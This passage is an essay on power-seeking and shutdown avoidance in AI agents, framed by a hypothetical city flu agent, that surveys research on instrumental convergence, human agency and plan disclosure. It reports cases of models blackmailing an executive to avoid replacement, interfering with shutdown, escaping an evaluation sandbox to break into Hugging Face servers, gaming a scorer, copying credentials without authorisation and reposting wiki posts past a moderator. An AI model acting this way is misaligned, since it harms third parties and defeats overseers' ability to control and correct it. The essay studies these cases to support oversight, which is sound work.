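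Thorstad also objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. The objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. One could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, which is absurd. A sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same. If so, the number of states on each side is also weak evidence about whether an agent would avoid shutdown.

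Thorstad's last objection is that agents do not get their values by shuffling numbers among possible actions. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but that does not show he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of actions greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him any more likely to be a criminal. A trained system likewise gets its values from a particular training process.

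#### Replies

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to bring training into the theory. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), they consider an agent that meets a choice about shutdown for the first time after training. Its training rewards don't determine how good shutdown is, so swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state the agent can return to repeatedly would not change any reward it received in training. Because the agent can collect that state's value many times but shutdown's only once, most goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown, provided the agent cares enough about the future. The flu agent is in the same position, because no reminder letter ever tested what it does when the council tries to switch it off. But the argument still relies on counting the goals that fit, and Thorstad can answer that training makes some of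 them far more likely than others.

Another reply drops the assumption that the agent chooses perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the argument still holds if the decision procedure is *retargetable*, meaning that changing its settings can direct it to different outcomes. If the agent stays on in most of the possible outcomes, most settings lead it to stay on. This covers many imperfect agents, though it too is a claim about most settings, not about the ones a developer ends up with.

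In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) give an argument that depends less on goals being random. They argue that heavy training for performance favours whatever gives an agent more ways to score highly, including continuing to run and gaining new abilities. Controls on the agent remove some of those ways, so training can also favour resisting them. Developers could penalise the agent for resisting controls, but Maier and colleagues doubt that developers can specify the penalties reliably.

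*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) comes closest to settling the dispute. Tarsney defines one position as more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about a larger set of probability distributions over outcomes. Survival usually counts as more powerful than destruction, because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing. Having information also usually makes a position more powerful, as does having money or energy under more idealised assumptions. When two positions can be ranked by power, an agent with a randomly chosen goal will tend to prefer the more powerful one.

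Which of two positions gives an agent more power often depends on the agent's goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first position lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome prefers the first position, which guarantees it a satisfactory result, while the second gives it a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can remove this problem completely.

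This limit matters less for an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive whatever the goal. It matters more in a world of many agents, where power is hard to get and nobody comes close to having all of it. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

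The flu agent is an easier case than the one these philosophers argue about, because its goal isn't random and the city knows roughly what it is. An agent that puts fewer deaths above everything else, with no end date, has reason to keep its budget as long as it predicts that it will do better than whoever replaces it. If it predicts that the health officer would do better, the same goal favours handing the budget over. Gallow and Thorstad both want to know an agent's goals and the choices it faces before they predict what it will do. For the flu agent, that prediction depends on a forecast of whether it or the health officer would do better, and the agent makes that forecast itself.

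### When one goal becomes several

Sub-goals can also go wrong when they have nothing to do with power. A large task has to be split up, and each part is easier to measure than the whole. Suppose the flu agent hands a second agent the sub-goal "give 10,000 more vaccinations by December", and that vaccination prevents one death per 500 doses in care homes but only one per 50,000 among students. Students are easier to reach, so the second agent sets up stalls on campus and meets its target. This prevents about 0.2 deaths, whereas the same doses in care homes would have prevented 20.

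The first agent had a reason for pursuing vaccinations, but the sub-goal left it out. Limits get lost in the same way. If the city told the first agent never to alarm people, but the second agent's instruction mentions only a number and a date, the second agent could send alarming letters without either agent disobeying the instruction it received. A third agent that writes the letters is one more step removed from what the city asked for.

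A system can also keep pursuing a sub-goal after it stops serving the original goal. If new evidence in November showed that the vaccine barely worked against that winter's strain, a planner that rechecked its original goal would switch to something else, while an agent that had only a vaccination target would go on vaccinating.

### Tests that corner the agent

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers as agents with access to a simulated company's email. In one version, the agent was told to promote American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. Many of the models blackmailed him. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs of one version of the scenario. The models' sub-goal was to avoid replacement, and this was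 often plain in their reasoning. Some recognised that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway.

The executive was fictional and no one was harmed. Anthropic had also designed the scenario to give the agent few other ways to protect its goal, so the 96 per cent is a poor guide to how often an agent in an ordinary office would do the same. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that researchers deliberately build the conflicts and threats of shutdown into such tests. The tests show that models can find this sub-goal and act on it when a scenario leaves them few other options.

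In a simpler experiment, Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of tasks and warned them that their computer would shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) points out that the rate of interference differed a lot between developers, with xAI's Grok 4 resisting most, and takes this as a sign that specific training choices cause the behaviour. If every sufficiently capable agent inevitably discovered self-preservation, one would expect less variation.

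*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) used tests in which a judge model scores whether another model's answers express reasoning about evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. It concludes that a high score does not establish that the model has a corresponding internal goal, or that it would behave the same way elsewhere. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that the theoretical argument for catastrophic resistance to shutdown needs substantial extra assumptions, and that the experimental argument needs much more evidence.

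### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious case so far also began with a test, but it caused real damage. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a security evaluation called ExploitGym, in which an agent must find a flaw in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden string of characters. The agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some may have no known solution.

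Agents that were stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They found a way to exchange messages, which let them share discoveries. They got access to the internet, where the answers might be. They then collected login credentials and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained some private data and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the incident came from the 198 that no model had solved.

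The evaluator METR and Redwood Research investigated separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack. The most common reason they gave in their chains of thought was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

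That sub-goal rested on a mistake. Within four hours the agents had a method that produced the answers, which were hidden strings, for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had found the answers legitimately. They spent days on ways around this check. The version that OpenAI was running had no such check, so the work gained them nothing. A planner with a false belief about its situation can produce sub-goals that do not serve its own goal.

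In its reasoning, one agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" and wrote that it "Could be risky", then added "Yet goal solution". Another noted that it should not harm real infrastructure and stopped. A third agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped treated this as permission and carried on. The instruction to stay within the test was lost between one agent and another, much as the city's limits could be lost between two flu agents. OpenAI also saw agents stop working on their own tasks and begin gathering credentials, access and information for the group.

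OpenAI was not monitoring chains of thought during these evaluations. It estimates that its present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The estimate is retrospective and comes from the company responsible, but the quoted reasoning makes it believable. Monitoring may give less warning with newer models, since OpenAI described its later GPT-6 Astra as "less monitorable".

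The case supports some parts of the theory better than others. As Bostrom's claim predicts, the agents pursued access and information as sub-goals of a task that mentioned neither. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe the limits of the environment had become more common during the main model's training and had earned reward. The evidence for survival as a sub-goal is much weaker. Agents recruited "sacrificial" colleagues, who deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer behaved, so whatever the agents were pursuing did not require each of them to keep running.

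Other facts limit how far the case generalises. The models' assigned task was to break into software, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure what they could do. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical". Greenblatt found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked outputs, but most of these were harmless tests of the faking technique.

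The outside investigation covered one week of data, though agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) complained to OpenAI that the company had set the investigation's terms. Greenblatt says the agreement with OpenAI limited the work to the agents' behaviour and did not cover whether the safeguards were effective.

### A wiki, a pipeline and some deleted files

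Weeks earlier, agents had done something similar on public websites. They had been assigned to look up facts on the web over several timed rounds. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents passed each other answers and links, tried to predict the next questions, and kept pages that helped them work out when their sessions were about to end. When a moderator began deleting the posts, the agents posted backup copies.

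The direct harm was small, mostly a volunteer's time and a cluttered archive. Still, the backups resemble the flu agent's winter on a small scale, because the agents worked around the one person trying to stop them. The researchers reconstructed the episode from the wiki's edit history, which records what the agents posted but not their reasoning. The sub-goals were visible to anyone who looked at the pages, but almost nobody visited them. OpenAI's network addresses first appeared on the site on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. OpenAI did not tell the public until September, after the researchers had published their report.

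A smaller case happened outside testing, when a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to keep a data pipeline running. One job could not read its files, so the model searched the computer for stored login credentials, copied them to another machine and restarted the job. The user had not authorised this. Keeping a pipeline running is an ordinary but broad goal, and getting access to the files became a sub-goal. The harm was that the credentials ended up somewhere their owner had not put them.

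Users have also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted files and databases. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, an entry in an automatically generated register of incidents, attributes the losses to the way the model interpreted instructions and permissions. It gives neither the users' instructions nor the model's reasoning, so it is unclear whether the deletions served a sub-goal, such as clearing space for a task, or were mistakes. An agent that misreads which folder it may empty poses a different danger from one that knowingly empties a folder it shouldn't, but the data loss alone doesn't show which happened.

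Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI has said other incidents, involving the UK AI Security Institute and the testing firm Irregular, were separate from the Hugging Face break-in. The agents on the message board had themselves discussed manipulating a person. One proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access. It flagged the idea as possible "social engineering" (tricking people into giving up access) and asked the others to agree or veto it, and they vetoed it.

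### Who reports these cases

The public record depends heavily on the companies, and they have not always announced such behaviour. OpenAI explained its silence about the wiki by saying it had historically handled misalignment as a research question, to be described in publications about its models. It promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and acknowledged that neither it nor the industry had a standard for doing so.

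OpenAI had already published research on finding failures in ordinary use. Its alignment blog describes using reasoning models to read conversations and look for signs, some of them subtle, that the model had not helped the user. This relies on people reacting to a bad result even when they do not know what went wrong. It should work well for a chatbot, but an agent that runs overnight has nobody to react to it, and the user whose credentials it copied might see only a working pipeline.

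METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Calculating a rate would also require the number of runs without incidents. METR wants the companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, including the "motives" behind them. Investigators could examine motives in the Hugging Face incident because they had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, whereas for the wiki they had the posts to work from.

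## How well-meant goals come to limit people's freedom

The residents want fewer flu deaths too, so the flu agent could limit their freedom while giving them what they asked for, and without breaking into anything. That raises the question of whether the limits are for their own good. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't raise this question, because Hugging Face did not want OpenAI's test agents to succeed. Philosophers call it *paternalism* when someone overrides people's choices for their own good. An AI system can behave this way with no view about what is good for people, because free choices make results harder to predict.

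### Persuading people or closing the theatres

Suppose the agent forecasts 115 flu deaths this winter and has two plans. It can close the theatres for two months, which would prevent 20 deaths. Or it can publish local infection figures every week and ask anyone with a cough to stay at home. This campaign prevents 30 deaths if people respond, because they also stay away from pubs and buses, and 10 if they ignore it. If the two responses are equally likely, both plans prevent 20 deaths on average, and an agent scored on the average has no reason to prefer either.

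But the hospitals have to set their January rotas before anyone knows how people will respond. If a wrong guess leads to two more deaths, the campaign prevents only 19 deaths on average, while the closure still prevents 20. Every later step that depends on what people decide can add deaths in the same way.

A target makes the difference larger. If the city asks for fewer than 100 deaths, closing the theatres leaves 95 and is sure to meet the target, while the campaign leaves either 85 or 105 and meets it half the time. The effect reverses if the forecast is 125 deaths, because closing the theatres would then leave 105 and be sure to miss, so the campaign is the better bet. A target therefore rewards the agent for making people predictable when it is on course to succeed, as the city presumably wants it to be. An agent told to get deaths "as low as possible" would both run the campaign and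 close the theatres.

This calculation leaves out the effect on theatregoers. Suppose the closure cancels 40,000 visits, and the campaign would have prevented half of them. Because people would have decided for themselves, they would mostly have skipped the visits they minded missing least. Someone whose daughter had the lead would still have gone. The agent could hardly work out which visits matter most without letting people choose.

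Better forecasting would help a little. If the agent could predict exactly how people would respond to the campaign, it would lose nothing by leaving them free to decide for themselves. But it could also use this skill to find the message that would keep the most people at home, whether or not the message was true.

### When the system does what people intend

The city never intended to do without theatres, but Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that understanding people's intentions is not enough to prevent such outcomes. They call a system intent-aligned if it picks whatever action it expects a person to rate highest, given what that person wants. The person rates the proposal and may not notice how it will affect the choices they have in five years. Working that out for everyone affected also takes the system a lot of computation.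 People with few and predictable wants are easier to satisfy, so the system can do better over time by making their wants simpler.

People may not notice this happening. Mitelut and colleagues review psychological research showing that feeling in control and being in control can come apart.

They also ran a simulation in which a person chooses 10,000 times among four options that are equally valuable in the long run. When only random events changed how much the person valued each option, the choices stayed spread across the four. The researchers then added an adviser that recommended whatever it expected the person to value most. Its influence on the options' values was 1/200 the size of the random influences. The person came to choose one option almost every time, though the adviser was truthful, knew the person's values and had no aims of its own.

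A push this small can matter because random pushes mostly cancel, while steady ones add up. If chance moves a value up or down by 1 each time, the total after 10,000 moves is typically around 100 above or below where it started. A steady push of 0.005 adds up to 50 over the same period. The push also reinforces itself, because the adviser recommends a favoured option more often, which makes it more favoured. Real people get bored, listen to their friends and distrust advisers, so the simulation shows that such narrowing is possible but not how strong it would be.

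Mitelut and colleagues argue that preserving people's agency, meaning their ability to choose and reach goals of their own, has to be a separate objective from following their intentions, because the system can change those intentions. They expect the objection that people intend to keep their freedom, so a system that narrows it was never aligned with their intentions. But a resident who has spent three winters without theatre may sincerely stop wanting it, and a system that checks her intentions will then find nothing wrong. Mitelut and colleagues concede that a system that chose people's goals for them might turn out to be safer and better for their well-being.

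Price and Vold raise a similar worry about what would happen if alignment succeeded. They think powerful machines would have to be ethically better than people to be safe, because people often ignore the suffering of strangers. Such machines could be expected to discourage lapses that people now take for granted, such as favouring their own group. Price and Vold call the resulting loss of autonomy the "destination" problem, and treat it separately from the problem of giving the machines the right values to start with. They suggest the machines might limit people's options so skilfully that nobody would notice.

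### Restriction, steering and dependence

Closing a theatre is an open restriction, the kind of loss that is easiest to see and measure. Researchers can list what residents could do in October and check which of those things they can still do in January. Mitelut and colleagues define a person's agency as a sum over the goals open to them, in which each goal counts for more if it serves their long-term well-being and they can achieve it. This measure resembles the mathematical definition of power as the ability to achieve many goals, but gives extra weight to goals that are good for the person.

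If an agent simply adds up the value of people's options, it can take away important ones without lowering the total. Suppose a funeral counts for 10, a concert for 3 and a trip to the market for 2. The agent could rule out all three and offer film subscriptions and grocery deliveries that also add up to 15, and the family would miss the funeral. Mitelut and colleagues therefore suggest weighting losses separately, so that gains elsewhere cannot simply cancel them. Somebody still has to choose the numbers, and two residents would choose differently.

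Steering changes what people know or think about their options without removing any. When the agent withholds the clinic's report, residents can still accept or refuse the vaccine, so a list of their options would show no loss. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers a better measure, counting people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly tell her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into ranking the economy above the trees, or draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she sends because she is busy.

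Dependence is harder to identify, because people can keep their options and know the facts but stop deciding for themselves. Relying on a machine can be harmless. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who use GPS instead of the stars have lost a skill without losing any control over where they go. Dependence on the flu agent would be a problem if the health officer could no longer tell a good plan from a bad one. If she has approved all forty of its plans, the plans may have been excellent, or she may have stopped reading them. Having her occasionally draft a plan without the agent would help show which is true.

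### Testing how chatbots treat people's choices

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, and the researchers kept 500 varied ones. OpenAI's o3 then marked each model's replies out of 10, deducting points for listed faults.

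| Behaviour | What the user's message contains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | An odd personal value, such as caring about palindromes, that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | One false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | A request that the model make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | A request for help towards an answer without being told it | 33.5% |
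| Maintain social boundaries | A proposal that the model become, say, a partner or a financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | A question with crucial information missing | 24.2% |

Anthropic's models did best overall. They scored 59.5 per cent on leaving big decisions to the user, against 17.8 for xAI's, but they were the worst at respecting unusual values. Newer models did not always score higher. The Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent on social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24. Newer models did ask clarifying questions more often, and the four newest in the study, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, scored between 62 and 81 per cent.

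xAI's models did well on the four behaviours that mostly follow from doing as the user asks. They did worst on the two that require resisting the user, which were leaving decisions to them and declining to be their partner. This fits Mitelut and colleagues' claim that doing what people want does not by itself protect their agency.

The scores rest on debatable judgments. An experienced user may prefer a model that guesses to one that keeps asking questions. The 468 people who marked some of the replies often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, each person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, while o3's agreement with the human average was 0.58. Each test was a single message, so the benchmark cannot detect dependence that builds up over months. None of the models is newer than 2025, and Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using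 the scores as a ranking or a target.

### A week of real conversations

To find out how often such things happen in real use, Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. The ratings mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what the user really values.

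About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5 per cent of those about health and wellness and under 1 per cent of those about software. The researchers calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, even the 1 in 1,300 rate would mean 76,000 cases of severe reality distortion potential daily.

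The assistant usually did harm by agreeing. It confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send. Some users came back with regrets, making remarks such as "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and signs of actions the user later saw as out of character appeared in 0.018 per cent. These are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong.

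Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Approval fell below average only when users showed signs of having acted on the AI's guidance or moral verdicts against their own values. Training a system on immediate approval therefore does little to discourage such conversations. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of such replies much.

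In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, since the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide. The larger model's ratings are also rough. More than 95 per cent fell within one level of a human's rating, but on a four-level scale about 60 per cent of random guesses would do so if all levels were equally common. The study covers one company's product, and researchers at that company led it.

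### Losing influence without anyone taking it

A whole society can become dependent without any single conversation going wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the Claude study, argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and these systems cannot run without people's work. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for human work matters more than it seems to, because nobody has seen a society without it. Governments that need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers have had reasons to educate and listen to them, while oil states that can manage without taxing their citizens tend to answer to them less.

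If AI takes over the work, those reasons weaken. In the city, nurses who had to turn mourners away from a funeral could refuse, and the council would have to take notice. If the agent enforces the rule with cameras and automatic fines, nobody has to agree to it. This can happen without the agent seeking power or disobeying anyone. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and governments that insist on keeping people in charge to lose out to those that do not.

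Remedies can shift the problem instead of solving it. If the state supports people who no longer earn wages, they become dependent on a state that depends less on them. In the milder version, people live comfortably but have little say in what happens. In the worse version, they struggle to afford land, energy and food while the economy grows rapidly.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the share of popular culture that people create. They would also track the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. They leave open where the tipping points lie and how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, since both could reduce the share of decisions that people make.

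Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives rather than measurements, and their case depends on the process continuing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this account and a related one, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside the gradual loss of human influence. A slow process gives people time to interrupt it with new laws or boycotts. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such efforts would succeed, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on influencing law and public opinion. They cite the tobacco industry's long campaign as a precedent, though many countries did eventually restrict smoking.

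### Who may restrict whom

Someone with flu who goes to the theatre also puts the people in the next row at risk. Public health law in many countries therefore lets officials close premises or isolate infectious people. Concern for people's options can support such laws, since a person who dies of flu loses every later choice. Sharma and colleagues accept a similar point about individuals, saying that immediate safety should come before empowerment when a user is in acute crisis. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some policy experts favour nudging people towards particular choices. The view that an AI system should never contribute to a restriction would be hard to defend.

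The health officer's authority to close theatres comes from a law that people can change. The agent has only a forecast, which cannot determine how many cancelled performances are justified to save one life.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is its own goal and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. They should follow a chain of command made up of the company's published rules and the instructions of developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result. If models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for a very large number of people.

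OpenAI extended this reasoning when it revised its rules in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists human agency among the five values that now organise the rules. According to the passages thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

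Restrictions that people choose for themselves are the easiest to justify, but even these cause disagreement. Suppose a user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. Under the revised rules, the model checks first and places the order if the user explicitly withdraws the earlier instruction. thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than that.

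OpenAI's position deals with a model that adopts a grand goal on its own initiative, but the city gave the flu agent its goal. The people who lose their theatres are also not the ones instructing the agent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does protect them with a commitment not to allow the company's models to be used to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. Moving money out of the council's reach would surely break that commitment, but a two-month closure might not. The 2026 revision also made the control of side effects a rule that users can override, as thezvi notes with regret, so a council could tell the agent to give less weight to side effects on other people.

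OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) states that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The company asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with its rules, and changed some of the rules where they did not. That is a reasonable way to choose defaults for a chatbot, but it gives a city's residents no say over their own theatres. They would have a say if the council had to review the agent's forecast and alternatives and vote before each closure.

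## What a system would disclose, and when

Before a council can vote on the agent's plan, the agent has to write it down in a form councillors can question. It starts by restating the goal as it understands it. It then divides the goal into a tree of smaller and smaller sub-goals, ending in individual actions. For each branch, it lists the money, staff, data and permissions it would use and the consequences it predicts, both good and bad. It also names the alternatives it rejected and the points at which it will stop and ask. The overseer approves, changes or refuses the plan. If the plan has to change after she has approved it, the agent stops and discloses the new version before continuing.

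### The flu agent's plan for December

On 1 December, with the same instruction as before and the same forecast of 115 flu deaths, the agent sends the health officer this:

| Part | The agent's entry |
|---|---|
| Goal as understood | Fewest possible flu deaths among city residents from 1 December to 28 February. Assumes that nobody loses access to a public place unless the council votes for it |
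| Sub-goal A | Give 5,000 more vaccine doses in care homes by 20 December |
| Needed for A | 100 nurse-days (£30,000), taken from the city's routine clinics |
| Predicted effects of A | 10 fewer deaths. About 1,500 routine check-ups move to January |
| Sub-goal B | Persuade people with a cough to stay at home |
| Needed for B | £20,000 for notices. Infection figures from the clinics, published every Friday |
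| Predicted effects of B | 10 fewer deaths if people ignore the notices, 30 if they respond. Up to 20,000 fewer theatre visits |
| Predicted total | 75 to 95 deaths |
| Alternative rejected | Close the theatres for two months instead of B. 20 fewer deaths and 40,000 cancelled visits. B does as well on average and leaves the choice to residents |
| Stop and ask | Before any closure. Before spending more than £50,000. If a clinic reports harm from a vaccine |
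| Expires | 31 December, 18:00, unless the health officer renews it |

The city never specified when winter ends or whose deaths count, so the agent has stated its own assumptions, which the health officer can see and correct. The end date also removes the agent's reason to spend two months lobbying for a bigger budget, because that could not help by the end of February. OpenAI wants its models to do something similar in smaller matters. In an example from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows these assumptions and lets the person correct them.

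Few people would object to vaccinating care homes, but a doctor might well object to postponing 1,500 check-ups. The postponement is visible only because the agent traced that branch of its plan far enough to show where the nurses would come from. Listing the rejected closure is also useful, because hospital managers who need firm numbers for their January rotas might prefer it and might not otherwise know it was an option.

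The health officer cannot read the whole tree of sub-goals. If every sub-goal divides into four, the top three levels contain 21 entries, and three more levels bring the total to 1,365. Cutting every branch off at the same depth would save reading but could hide what happens to the nurses. It would be better for the system to show more of a branch wherever it restricts people, takes staff or money from something else, withholds information or affects who can stop the agent, and to leave branches such as room booking collapsed.

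The agent would still decide which branches to fold, so the health officer should open some at random. If 3 of 100 folded branches contain something objectionable and she opens 20, she has about an even chance of finding at least one of the 3.

### An agent that thinks before it acts

Nobody has put the whole procedure into practice in this form, but several people and companies have proposed or built parts of it. Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind and the chief AGI scientist at Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do at least the kinds of thinking that people typically can. In his 2023 talk, he said that a safe AGI must have a model of the world at least as good as a person's, reasoning at least as reliable as a person's, and a clear specification of the values people want it to follow. Software would take the agent through a "cognitive loop",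 in which it uses all three to choose an action. Legg wants the agent to be at least as ethical as a competent, highly ethical person. He asked the audience to tell him what was wrong with the idea.

The title, *System Two Safety*, borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for slow, deliberate thought. Legg explained the comparison in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. A model that gives the first answer that comes up is using something like System One, which is quick and intuitive. Training it on people's preferences improves those first answers, but Legg compares this to training oneself out of a bad habit and does not expect it to be very robust. He wants the model to list its options, predict what each would lead to, and then judge them ethically.

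In the interview, Legg also calls for human review, which the talk leaves out. He wants people to question the system at length about its understanding of ethics, and to keep checking its decisions and reasoning after release. Patel objected that a system that has read everything also understands Maoist ethics, so understanding the right values does not ensure that it follows them. Legg answered that people have to specify the principles and then check that the system follows them consistently, at least as well as a group of human experts. The proposal therefore depends heavily on whether the reasoning people check is the reasoning that produced the decision.

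If the flu agent worked this way, it would choose a plan itself and people would examine its reasoning afterwards. That could improve its later decisions, but the theatres might already be closed by the time anyone read the reasoning. For steps that are hard to undo, the council needs to see the reasoning before the agent acts. Legg also mentioned a DeepMind project that would fit here, Deliberative Dialogue, led by Geoffrey Irving. It uses a kind of debate about the actions an agent could take, which people review with help from AI. A debate might give the council a better case for the rejected closure than two sentences from the agent that rejected it.

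### Agreeing the limits first

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) takes an approach closer to a contract. The agent and the user agree on a scope of autonomy, because asking for confirmation at every step would often be impractical. The scope sets which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects it may cause and when it must pause.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, and tells the assistant to book everything through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the assistant lists the flights, three hotel nights and local transport. It says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights, proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, neither of which the user had mentioned, and asks whether to go ahead.

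OpenAI suggests storing the scope as a record with fields for the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost, limits on particular tools and any further details in free text. The flu agent's record might allow the clinic booking system and the public notice board, cap costs at £50,000 and set an end date of 31 December. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, every scope must have a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. The rules forbid hacking, deception, acquiring resources and starting further agents unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorises them.

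The agent may not leave the agreed scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. If a wider scope would give substantially better results, it has to ask. This can lead to worse outcomes. Suppose that on Christmas Eve the flu agent has spent its £50,000 and finds that another £5,000 of testing would probably save a life. If nobody answers its request, it can't spend the extra money. But if the agent could make exceptions for good causes, it would be hard to hold to any limit, because it regards everything it does as serving a good cause.

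The London list, which contains limits but no predicted consequences or rejected options, is enough for a hotel booking. A council asked to close its theatres would also need to know what the agent expects the closure to achieve and what the alternatives are.

### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

OpenAI kept the London trip when it revised these rules on 29 October 2026. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the revision retains the $4,000 limit, the 24-hour deadline and the ban on exceeding them for the user's own good. Clubic doesn't mention the record format or the shutdown timer, so a city that wanted either should write it into its own contract.

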